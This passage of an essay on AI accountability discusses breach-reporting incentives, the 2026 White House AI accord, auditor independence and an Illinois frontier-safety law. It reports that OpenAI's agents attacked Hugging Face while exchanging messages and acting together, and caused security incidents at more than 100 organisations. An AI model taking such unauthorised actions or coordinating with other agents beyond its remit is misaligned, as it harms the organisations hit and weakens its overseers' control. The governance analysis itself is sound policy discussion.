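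The audience depended on the company it might punish to tell it what had happened. If outsiders would discover one concealed breach in ten, a developer that weighs only the penalties will report a breach only if the penalty for hiding it is more than ten times the penalty for reporting it. The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a duty would work best if the penalty for silence were much heavier than the penalty for reporting, or if agencies became better at detecting breaches.

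OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches during a review that followed its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) briefly notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the agents in that attack exchanged messages and acted together. This fits the theory that talk alone can work well between agents with a shared aim.

By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents that its agents had caused, and it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search its records for more incidents. Outsiders can learn more from this spending than from a fee of the same size, because the search turns up incidents that embarrass the company. But OpenAI runs the search and decides what counts as an incident.

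The Medicare agent had not promised anything, so the hearing dealt with a harm rather than a broken promise. OpenAI was the agent's developer, operator and principal, so Parliament knew whom to question. If the second hospital's purchasing agent kept the whole rebate, a committee would have to decide whether to question the hospital, the procurement firm or the developer.

### A voluntary accord and a legal duty

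On 29 September 2026, a week before the hearing, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agrees to monitor its models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agrees to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

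The AI accord that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it morally binding. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. A government task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report should appear around the beginning of February 2027.

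Auditors objected that the accord leaves their own work unregulated. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. Both writers work in the auditing business and could gain from stricter rules, but their concern has a precedent in TRUSTe, which certified websites with little checking.

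A board committee can also be a weaker audience than voters, because directors can lose their seats if the executive they removed returns. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the CSET report. The New York Times reported that Altman complained about the report's criticism of OpenAI's safety work and praise of Anthropic's, and tried to push her off the board. This was one of several tensions before the board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

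Illinois has gone further than the accord. In the summer of 2026 it enacted a law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first such duty in any American state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out the penalties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the rules on publishing results. The two arrangements compare as follows:

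| | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside check** | An auditor or evaluator, with no common method | An independent audit every year |
| **Who receives the results** | A committee of the company's board | The law includes rules on reporting and publication |
| **Penalty for a breach** | None in law | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| **Start** | Signed on 29 September 2026 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |

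Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's search of its own records would cost more than $1 million in two days, and a $3 million fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard. The audits may matter more, because they could inform customers, investors and legislators who can hurt a developer more than the fine can. But under both arrangements the developer finds its own auditor, who has the same conflict of interest as an arbitrator paid by the depositor.

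The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith. It therefore imposes a lying cost, but a capped one. That cost applies to what a developer says about its conduct, and the developer can still change the framework itself. Skadden explains that a developer must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A company could therefore apparently drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply by publishing the change and its reasons.
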